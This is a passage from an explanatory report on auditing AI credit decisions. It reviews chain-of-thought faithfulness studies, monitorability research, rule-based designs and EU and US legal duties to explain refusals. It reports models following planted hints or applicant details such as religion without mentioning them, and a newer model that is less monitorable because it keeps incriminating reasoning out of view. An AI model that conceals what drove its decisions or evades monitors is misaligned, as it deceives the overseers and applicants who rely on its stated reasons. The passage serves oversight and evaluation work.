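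In 2025, Anthropic published a test of this, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment and extends it to 12 models with public weights. The procedure is a form of counterfactual re-running:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, treat the hint as having influenced it.
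4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Both studies used six kinds of hint. In Young's version, three hints claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that the answer came from unauthorised access to a database. The other three supplied an answer key as metadata, described what an automatic grader expected, or moved the target answer to the top of the list. Young's models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in such cases. Anthropic's figures are as Young reports them.

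| Model | Study | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much these rates depend on the test. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. The choice of judge greatly affects the rates. Across all 12 models, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, while a procedure that searched for keywords before consulting other models found it in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

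Models acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access in 79.4% of the cases where it changed their answer, but the hint about a supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. For a bank, omitting the earlier answer is more worrying, because a model that follows an earlier decision could repeat a colleague's mistake without mentioning it.

Acknowledgements of the hint often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning in 93% of cases but never in its final answer. Young interprets such gaps as suppression, though a short final answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that logged only the final answer would have no record of the acknowledgement.

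A rate of 25% means that in three-quarters of the cases where a hint seemed to change the answer, the model's reasoning did not reveal it. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of what the model writes is false, or that the model left out the hint deliberately. Even a model that reliably mentions planted hints could omit other influences. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to report. Young asked each question once without a hint, using hosted models whose output can vary even at temperature 0.

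### A test with loan applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the bank's problem in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They looked for details that changed the decision but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

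One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either explanation. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Either explanation would look reasonable to an auditor who saw only that one.

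A single pair like this proves little, because the model answered each version only once and its decision might have varied even if the two versions had been identical. The evidence comes from the imbalance across all the pairs. Suppose the two versions receive different decisions in 150 of 2,500 pairs. If chance were the only cause, each version should be the one approved in about 75 of those. If one version is approved in 120 and the other in 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the difference in approval rates is 90 out of 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points.

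The actual effects were about that size. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses to the pairs where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 points, usually without mentioning gender. Two models favoured formally written applications by 3 to 4 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. They acknowledge that a language model wrote the paired versions and may have changed more than the intended detail. To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain details without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases.

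### Why the reasoning can still be useful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option, find a good argument for it and choose it because of that argument. The written argument would then show how the model reached its answer, but not why it reconsidered that option.

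The case for reading a chain of thought is strongest for tasks that the model can't do without one. A model asked to add up 60 transactions from a bank statement may have to write down running totals, because it can't hold the whole calculation in its internal values. A mistake in the fortieth transaction will probably be visible in the text, and the later totals will depend on it. In the loan decision, by contrast, a model could form an impression of the applicant without writing anything and then write a page that supports it.

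*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites evidence that fits this distinction. In a benchmark called MonitorBench, a planted cue was harder to detect from a model's reasoning when it mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps. Most hints in multiple-choice tests mainly affect the answer, since a model can adopt the suggested letter without any reasoning. Those tests may therefore understate how much the written reasoning reveals about long calculations.

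The bank can test whether its model's decision depends on the written reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied considerably between tasks. If the bank's model still refused the applicant after someone deleted half the reasoning, that half probably had little effect on the decision.

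Arcuschin and colleagues add the qualification that written reasoning can be necessary to a model's answer and still be incomplete. A model might need its written totals to calculate an applicant's debts, but the applicant's name could then influence whether it treats those debts as acceptable. The totals would be faithful, but the written reasoning would omit the name's influence.

### Faithfulness and monitorability in late 2026

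Someone watching a model for misconduct may not need a full explanation. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour from the available text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that developers need to measure monitorability separately from faithfulness. They studied three models with public weights to show why.

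When the models reasoned about security flaws in software, tests of their internal values found relevant information that affected their behaviour. A monitor that had the correct answer still did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. When the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Evidence about what happens inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch the behaviour, and a monitor can succeed without showing how the model works.

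*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for successful monitoring and proposes that developers regularly publish measurements of each. One condition is that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. Models would no longer meet this condition if they did more of their reasoning in internal values instead of text.

Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying model card calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

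OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do rather than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall, and that it found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. It still concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. For a bank, this means that test results for one model's reasoning don't carry over to the model that replaces it.

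Paired re-runs of the kind Arcuschin and colleagues used don't depend on the model's own account, so they would work on Astra as well as on an older model. But they find only the influences someone thought to test. The researchers had a language model propose the details to vary, so any detail it didn't propose went untested. A bank that let a language model decide on loans would face the same problem with every application, since each one contains free text that could affect the decision in ways nobody anticipated.

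## Confining the model inside fixed rules

Engineers often avoid this problem by keeping the language model out of the deciding step. The model extracts facts from documents or proposes an action, and ordinary code then applies written rules to the result. An applicant's religion or writing style can affect the decision only by changing the facts the model extracts.

### How the design works

Suppose the bank drops its scoring model and writes a rule instead. It declines anyone whose repayments, on the new loan and existing debts together, would exceed 40% of monthly income. An application then goes through five steps:

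1. The language model reads the payslip and returns a few named fields, such as the monthly income and the pay date.
2. Code checks the form of each field, for instance that the income is a positive number.
3. Code calculates the share. The new loan costs 800 a month and the existing debts cost 500, so with an income of 3,200 the share is 1,300/3,200, or 40.6%.
4. Code compares 40.6% with the 40% limit and declines the application.
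5. Code logs the fields, the calculation, the rule and the outcome.

Only the step that reads the payslip uses a learned component, and anyone who can read the rule can check the rest by hand. The bank can also tell the applicant that an income of 3,250 or existing debt payments of 480 would have been enough. It doesn't need an attribution method to calculate these figures, so nobody can argue about which method it should have used.

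Engineers can also test rules like this over the whole range of inputs. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) describe a rule-based planner for small investments, whose broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. They ran the planner on amounts from $250 to $5,000 and found that between $625 and $1,000, it could split the cash into two orders and pay two fees instead of one. They corrected the rule and added a test that fails if the planner ever pays more than the single-order fee.

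Some systems let the language model apply the rules as well. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the model receives one rule and the loan application, and returns a verdict with a justification. The verdict can be that the application complies, that it doesn't, that an exception applies, that information is missing or that a person needs to review it. This lets a bank use rules that nobody has turned into code, but the decision again depends on a learned model. The verdicts for missing information and human review are worth copying in a rule-based system, which might otherwise have to approve or decline an application based on an unreadable payslip.

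*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models make systematic errors on rules with nested exceptions, such as a limit that doesn't apply to people with large savings unless they borrowed the savings. The paper presents its own product, which translates the rules into logical constraints and has a solver evaluate them. The product matched the benchmark's formal rules in every area tested, but the paper acknowledges that this follows from running the rules as written. The match doesn't show that the rules capture the law or policy correctly.

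### A wrong refusal with every rule followed

Suppose the payslip shows an income of 5,200 but the language model reads 3,200, perhaps because a fold in the paper runs through the 5. The correct share is 1,300/5,200, or 25%, well within the limit. But the code receives 3,200, calculates 40.6%, declines the application and logs every step accurately. A re-run gives the same refusal. The bank's explanation that an income of 3,250 would have been enough states the rule correctly, but it is absurd to an applicant who earns 5,200.

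Whether a check catches this depends mainly on whether it brings in any new information about the income.

| Check | Would it catch the misreading? |
|---|---|
| The income is a positive number in a plausible range | No, because both figures are plausible |
| A second run gives the same result | No, if the reader is deterministic |
| The rules pass all their tests | No, because the rules are correct |
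| The log is complete and unaltered | No, because the reader did return 3,200 |
| The figure 3,200 appears in the payslip's text | Only if separate software read the 5 correctly and no other box contains 3,200 |
| Pay minus deductions equals take-home pay | Yes, if the reader got the other figures right |
| The income matches the application form | Yes, if the applicant entered 5,200 |
| A different model reads the same payslip | Probably, unless the fold misleads both models |
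| An employee checks a random 2% of payslips | Only one time in 50 |
| The applicant confirms the figure before the decision | Very probably |

Searching the source for the extracted text can work well when the source is already digital text. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes using a language model to extract courts' findings of fact from written opinions in criminal cases. The model occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms, but checking its output against the source effectively eliminated the invented text. For a scanned payslip, other software has to read the page first, and it may make the same mistake as the model.

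*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank that checks whether securities meet the bank's eligibility criteria. One step extracts data from a document, and a second step interprets only that data. This limits what can bias the interpretation, but the second step can't check a figure against the document. The system sends ambiguous documents to a person rather than risk accepting an ineligible security.

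For a central bank, accepting the wrong security is the more serious error. A commercial lender similarly loses money when it approves the wrong person, but a mistaken refusal mostly harms the applicant. A lender that copied the central bank's priorities might check incomes carefully before approving loans but hardly at all before refusing them, and so miss the case in which an income of 5,200 became 3,200.

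### What a correctness proof covers

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, the most ambitious version of the design, along with a mathematical proof. Several AI agents propose actions, and a central checker accepts or rejects them. The checker is ordinary code and is the only component that can change the shared records. Each agent can read only the part of the records it needs.

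Sterling gives the example of a system with a budget of $100,000. One agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase is within the budget, so agents that check only their own purchases could spend $105,000 between them. In Agentic Redux, the checker checks purchases against the whole budget, accepting one and rejecting the other. It records each decision once, with the reason for any rejection, in a log that it can add to but not edit.

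The budget limit is an invariant, because it must always hold. If I is the set of invariants and s₀ is the starting state of the records, the main theorem amounts to

$$s_0 \models I \ \text{ and every accepted change preserves } I \;\Rightarrow\; s_n \models I \ \text{ for every later state } s_n$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof is by induction. The records satisfy the invariants at the start and no accepted change breaks them, so the invariants always hold, whatever the agents propose, even when a language model hallucinates or an attacker has manipulated it.

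If a bank's records already break a rule when the system starts, the theorem guarantees nothing. Sterling lets a human supervisor override the checker, and the guarantee holds only if every override preserves the invariants. The proof does not cover whether the invariants express the right policy or whether the system faithfully records facts from the outside world.

The misread payslip is a wrong fact from outside. The bank could state an invariant that it never declines anyone whose recorded share is 40% or less. The refusal satisfies that invariant because the recorded income is 3,200, and the proof remains valid.

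Sterling adds that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer to watch for the behaviour the proof rules out. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs. Sterling found errors in earlier versions and believes the published ones are sound, but an auditor should have someone else check them before relying on them.

### Deciding where to put the checks

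Checking every output of a language model would be slow, and many differences between runs don't matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting the model vary freely inside a bounded stretch of work and checking the result before anything else depends on it. They call this a Deterministic Envelope. Before the run, the team fixes the properties that later steps will use and the conditions those properties must meet. A result y leaves the envelope only if it passes:

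$$\text{accept } y \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

Here π(y) stands for the properties that matter and C for the conditions. Their example is a coding agent that adds a check on account numbers to a payment system. Two runs produce differently structured code that passes all the tests, and the envelope accepts both. Another run uses an unapproved software library, so the envelope rejects it. If nobody specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, one accepted version might allow them and another might not.

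The payslip reader has a similar gap. If the only condition is that the income must be a positive number, 3,200 and 5,200 both pass, although they lead to opposite decisions. Also requiring the income to match the application form would stop the wrong figure.

Mandl and colleagues recommend using language models mainly where a result is easier to check than to produce. Payslips don't clearly meet this test, because checking the figure 3,200 against the image means reading the payslip again. For results that are hard to check, they suggest sampling or later review if the effect is reversible, and human approval or no language model if it isn't. A bank can formally reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

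The proposal is conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their guidelines improve real processes. But they cite Dhage's measurements of AI agents doing regulated tasks. Checking the format of the agent's whole plan before it used any tools removed the remaining variation between runs in most set-ups, while checks on the output alone had mixed effects. Dhage measured repeatability, so these results don't show whether the plans were good.

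### What happened in experiments

Barbieri and colleagues tested how well two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced investment orders that obeyed fixed rules. An order was invalid if, for example, it exceeded the available cash, incurred an avoidable fee or was too small to justify its fee. Ordinary code checked every order. Each model handled 24 difficult scenarios three times with each kind of prompt.

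| What the prompt supplied | GPT-5.5 runs with valid orders | Opus 4.8 runs with valid orders |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 60% | 53% |
| The rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The fee arithmetic, already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Explaining the rules barely helped, but doing the arithmetic in code removed nearly all the failures. GPT-5.5 had mostly split orders in ways that cost more, or placed orders that were too small. Opus 4.8 had often given no amounts at all. This is good evidence for moving calculations out of the language model, but weaker evidence of how often models fail for other reasons, because the researchers chose cash amounts around the fee thresholds to make the arithmetic difficult.

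They also built an artificial adviser that chose nearly the same investments as a reference system but split its orders badly. Across 120 scenarios, its choices overlapped with the reference system's by 94% and never varied between runs, yet only 58% of its runs were valid. A bank that judged the adviser by its agreement with a trusted system would have missed the invalid runs. The rule checker can also miss errors in the recorded cash and holdings, because it takes those records as correct.

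DFAH-Bench includes a banking study of the effect of requiring a model to approve an agent's actions. Khatchadourian used an existing simulation of a bank's customer service, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes the customer's records. Every arrangement included structural checks, code that confirms, for example, that a proposed action is in a usable form and that a policy is present. In two arrangements, a model also had to judge whether the policy and the evidence supported the action. One used the same language model as the agent, and the other used a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts. The agent attempted 90 tasks three times under each arrangement.

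| Arrangement | Completed | Failed | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks alone | 121 | 139 | 10 |
| With approval by a language model | 81 | 182 | 7 |
| With approval by a fixed-choice model | 70 | 193 | 7 |

The missing outcomes can't change the order. Even if all seven unknown runs with the fixed-choice model had succeeded, it would have completed 77 tasks, fewer than the 81 already known for the language model. The language model could have reached at most 88, well below 121. But the gaps prevented the statistical tests Khatchadourian had planned, so the results describe these runs and don't support a general ranking. The data also haven't been released, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

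The best-performing arrangement in the table was also the most permissive, because its structural checks didn't apply the bank's policy to the facts of each case. The arrangements with an approving model may have completed less because they correctly stopped bad actions, stopped good ones or failed to reach a verdict. Khatchadourian is clear that the results don't show which arrangement was safer, so the table doesn't establish that rules are better than models.

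Much of the difference may come from a limit on input size. When the input was too long, the software denied the action without consulting the approving model, and three denials ended the run. Denials ended 71 runs with the language model, and in 67 of those the size limit caused every denial. With the fixed-choice model, denials ended 108 runs, 57 of them because of the size limit alone. Nobody knows how many of these runs would have succeeded with a larger limit.

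A smaller test is more informative about policy. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations in which explicit rules determined whether to allow an action, block it or ask for more evidence. The language model's verdict matched the rules in 82.6% of its usable answers, compared with 54.5% for the fixed-choice model. The fixed-choice model approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that it should have allowed. The correct answers came from ordinary code, so a bank with rules this explicit could use that code instead of a model.

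A model that approves an agent's requests may also respond to the reasons the agent gives. In one selected case, a referral offer had expired. The fixed-choice model approved 18 of 20 requests when its input included the agent's written reasoning, and 1 of 20 when it didn't. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so this doesn't prove that the argument made the difference. Code that compares today's date with the expiry date would give the same answer with or without the reasoning.

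### Using a model that people can read

Written rules are easy to follow, but the people who write them may not know which facts predict repayment. A bank can instead train a model on past loans and restrict it to a form that people can read. Suppose training produced this scorecard, where approval requires 4 points.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | 3 |
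| Repayments at or below 40% of income | 2 |
| Same job for at least two years | 1 |

An applicant with no missed payments, a recorded repayment share of 40.6% and a new job gets 3 points and is refused. Anyone can see that either a slightly lower share or more time in the job would have led to approval. The points come from data, but the calculation is as easy to inspect as a handwritten rule.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions. A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin thinks that adding explanations to black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. One reason to agree is that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong unless it matches the model in every case, in which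 case the organisation could use the explanation as its model.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. It says most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. One of its examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

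Readable models may be about as accurate as complex ones on data such as income, debts and missed payments, which weakens the usual objection that they are less accurate. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same loans, so one of them may well be simple. Kapoor and Narayanan's work on civil wars also showed that complex models can lose their advantage once the test is corrected. A bank can check this for its own loans by building both kinds of model and comparing them on the same held-out data.

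The objection is stronger for text and images. A short scorecard can't extract an income from a photographed payslip. *What Are the Facts?* reports that handwritten rules weren't enough to extract facts from court opinions, because nobody could list every wording a court might use. Rudin suggests that interpretable models could replace black boxes in some computer vision tasks. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* reports that simple methods without language models did well even on the central bank's fairly complex task. A bank should try simple methods first, but it will probably still need a black box for some payslips.

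*The Secrets of Machine Learning* lists handwriting recognition among the low-stakes tasks for which the field developed its methods. Reading one digit is low-stakes on its own, but it becomes as high-stakes as a loan decision when that decision depends on the digit.

A readable model can also have unreadable inputs. Suppose a language model reads the applicant's bank statements and returns a "financial stability" rating of 0.4, and the scorecard gives 2 points for a rating above 0.5. The applicant can see that they missed 2 points because of the rating, but not what the rating means or how to dispute it. A misread income is easier to challenge, because the payslip shows the correct figure. A bank that wants to keep its scorecard open should therefore use the language model to extract facts that someone can check against a document, not to make overall judgments.

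### Whether language models are the wrong basis for these decisions

Vandeventer and colleagues go further than Rudin and argue that language is the wrong basis for quantitative decisions. Their main argument is that a description of data leaves information out, and no model that sees only the description can recover it. They put a lower limit on the resulting error rate:

$$P(\text{error}) \geq \frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

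Here m is the number of possible answers and η is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after reading the description. Suppose there are 1,025 possible incomes and the phrase "a comfortable income" leaves 64 of them equally likely. That is 6 bits of uncertainty, so any model that has to name the exact income from the phrase, however large it is or however long it was trained, will be wrong at least (6 − 1)/10, or half, of the time.

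The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't apply to a model whose prompt includes the payslip. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that putting the original data in the prompt works for small, self-contained tasks, though they say the full records of a large organisation won't fit. Their claim that language models lose reproducibility by construction is too strong, because their own definition requires only that the same input, settings and version give the same output. A model with batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed can meet that definition.

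They recommend that a language model handle requests and write up results while a model trained on the organisation's own data does the calculation. They count a language model's use of a calculator for arithmetic and a database for facts as support for their view. They concede that requiring an explicit structure may sometimes reduce accuracy, but cite Rudin's argument that the loss is often smaller than people assume.

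Their main evidence is a security system that looks for intruders moving through a computer network. A model of the network chooses what to investigate, and a language model only writes the report. On held-out attacks, 91% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 87% of the malicious events. The evaluation compared it with other systems based on network structure, but not with a version in which the language model made the decisions, so it can't show that keeping the language model out of that role improved the decisions.

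The invented bank already follows most of this advice, since its language model only reads the payslip. Vandeventer and colleagues would also want the model to decline to answer when the evidence is poor, which they say language models don't naturally do. The bank could allow "unclear" as an answer and send those payslips to an employee. This would prevent the wrong refusal only if the model returned "unclear" for the folded payslip instead of 3,200. The bank can measure how often the model returns "unclear" instead of a wrong income by testing it on damaged payslips whose incomes the bank already knows.

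## Accountability: what courts, regulators and auditors require

Suppose the bank tests its payslip reader on damaged payslips and finds that it misreads one in fifty. This doesn't help the applicant whose income of 5,200 was read as 3,200 unless someone can make the bank disclose the result, defend its use of the reader and correct the refusal. Step 5 of the argument depends on such a person or body existing.

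### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, a body such as a court, regulator or audit office that questions and judges it. The paper divides this relationship into seven elements, and a log supplies few of them.

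| Element | In the loan refusal | What the log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | The bank and a court or regulator | Nothing |
| An obligation on the actor | A law that makes the bank answer | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | Reasons for the refusal and for the 0.60 cut-off | Some evidence for the explanation, little for the justification |
| Conduct | Choosing the models, approving the cut-off, refusing the loan | A record of much of it |
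| Questions from the forum | Why 0.60 and not 0.55? | Some of the answers |
| Judgment | A finding that the refusal was lawful or unlawful | Facts to base it on |
| Possible consequences | A fine, compensation or a fresh decision | Nothing |

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum never imposes any consequences. He avoids the word "sanctions" because forums such as ombudsmen often can't punish anyone but still get results. An ombudsman may expose a failing agency and leave parliament to put pressure on the responsible minister.

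By this definition, publishing records isn't enough. The bank could put every log entry online, with personal details removed, but that wouldn't require anyone to read the entries or allow anyone to question the bank about them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation. A vendor that calls its software accountable because it logs every step is using the word in this second sense.

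Records still matter because a forum has to find out what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists what accountability involves: establishing facts, assigning causes and responsibility, setting and applying standards, and having the means to punish misconduct. A log helps mainly with establishing facts. Without one, a court might never learn whether the payslip reader returned 3,200 or an employee typed it.

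Nian and colleagues go further and claim that no AI agent system can be accountable without being auditable. That follows from their definition of accountability, which is narrower than Bovens's. In Bovens's sense, a regulator could still hold a bank accountable if it kept no records, for instance by fining it for the missing records, but the regulator might be unable to judge the refusal itself.

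### A refusal over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a refusal much like the invented one. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company claimed a trade secret and lost in court in 2019. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment was that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

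When CK tried to enforce the 2019 decision, the city of Vienna replied that the company had already done enough. She went to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
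- to check all this, a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how much of this the law required. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not meet the standard.

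The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, but it didn't rule that this would be enough in her case. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court has to decide the dispute.

The same right would cover the hypothetical refusal if the bank operated in the EU, because no employee looked at the application. The bank couldn't satisfy it by sending the applicant the scoring model's weights and the full log entry for application 48213. This is a serious problem for step 4 of the argument, which treats a traced decision as an explained one. The statement that an income of 3,600 and debt payments of 300 would have led to approval is much closer to what the court described.

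The explanation must also match how the decision was made. The court held that if the actual assessment differed from the equal weighting the company had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. A bank that used a language model to make the decision could have the same problem if it sent the applicant the model's written reasoning without checking that the decision depended on it.

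Another part of the same article may be more useful to an applicant whose payslip was misread, because it gives people access to their personal data so that they can check it. Someone who earns 5,200 would see the mistake as soon as the bank disclosed that it had recorded 3,200.

Checking the calculation is harder, and the court didn't adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

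Determinism would help at this stage because an expert working for the court could re-run the application, confirm the 0.58, and test whether the two changes in the bank's explanation lead to approval. A cryptographic proof of procedural regularity could also show that the bank used the same rule for everyone, but the bank would still have to explain that rule in terms the applicant could understand.

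### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act directly requires logs, though not yet for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It classes these systems as high-risk, the category to which its strictest duties apply.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. It must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

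None of these articles requires identical outputs, and they don't clearly require logs detailed enough to reconstruct one person's case. A log could help the bank monitor its payslip reader and still omit the discarded reading of 3,280. The six-month minimum would be too short for an applicant whose complaint reaches a court after two years, unless other law required the bank to keep the evidence longer.

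*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these three articles for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the group includes credit assessment. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists eleven changes made by the regulation, none of them to the content of the three articles.

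Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those doesn't apply until December 2027. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would therefore have a weak case under Article 86 and a much better one under the GDPR.

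Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It will probably matter most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

Even in 2028, the invented bank might have no obligations under the Act. The amended text exempts high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the official explanation of the amendment, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model once one unit is lawfully on the market. A bank could therefore adopt an exempt system in 2028 if the developer sold the first copy in 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

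This gives a bank a legal reason to freeze its pipeline, in addition to making results repeatable. A frozen pipeline could stay exempt from the logging duties for years, while a bank that redesigned its payslip reader to catch more errors might have to comply with all of them. Banks and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining the scoring model on newer loans counts as a significant change in design.

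### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to explain refusals long before they used language models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

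Under Regulation B, a lender giving its reasons for denying credit can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. "Your score was 0.58 and our minimum is 0.60" would break the rule even if it were true, repeatable and supported by the log. The lender would have to give the real reasons, such as insufficient income or excessive debts.

The official commentary on the rule lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons behind a credit score. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for people who only just pass. The two methods can give opposite answers. In the earlier example, the lender's score rises by 0.1 for each thousand of monthly income and falls by 0.2 for each thousand of debt payments. Suppose an applicant earns 3.2 thousand and pays 0.5 thousand, the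 averages for all applicants are 3.0 and 0.1, and the averages for people who only just pass are 4.0 and 0.8. The first method identifies debt payments as the main reason for the low score, while the second identifies income.

| Compared with | Points from income | Points from debt payments | Reason to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.02 higher | 0.08 lower | Debt payments |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.08 lower | 0.06 higher | Income |

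Either reason would satisfy the commentary. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so the letter might list only "income". The applicant would learn less from that letter than from the kind of explanation the EU court suggested, which shows what would have changed the result.

US law is stricter than the EU AI Act about keeping evidence. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The bank would have to keep the payslip or a copy for that long. But applicants generally have five years to sue, so the bank could lawfully have deleted the payslip before the case began.

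The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the rule applies to complex algorithms. In the first, it concluded that a lender can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate, specific reasons. In the second, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason from a sample form when it wasn't the real one. The circulars explain a duty that Regulation B already imposes, so the duty would remain even if they were withdrawn. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should check whether a circular still stands before citing it.

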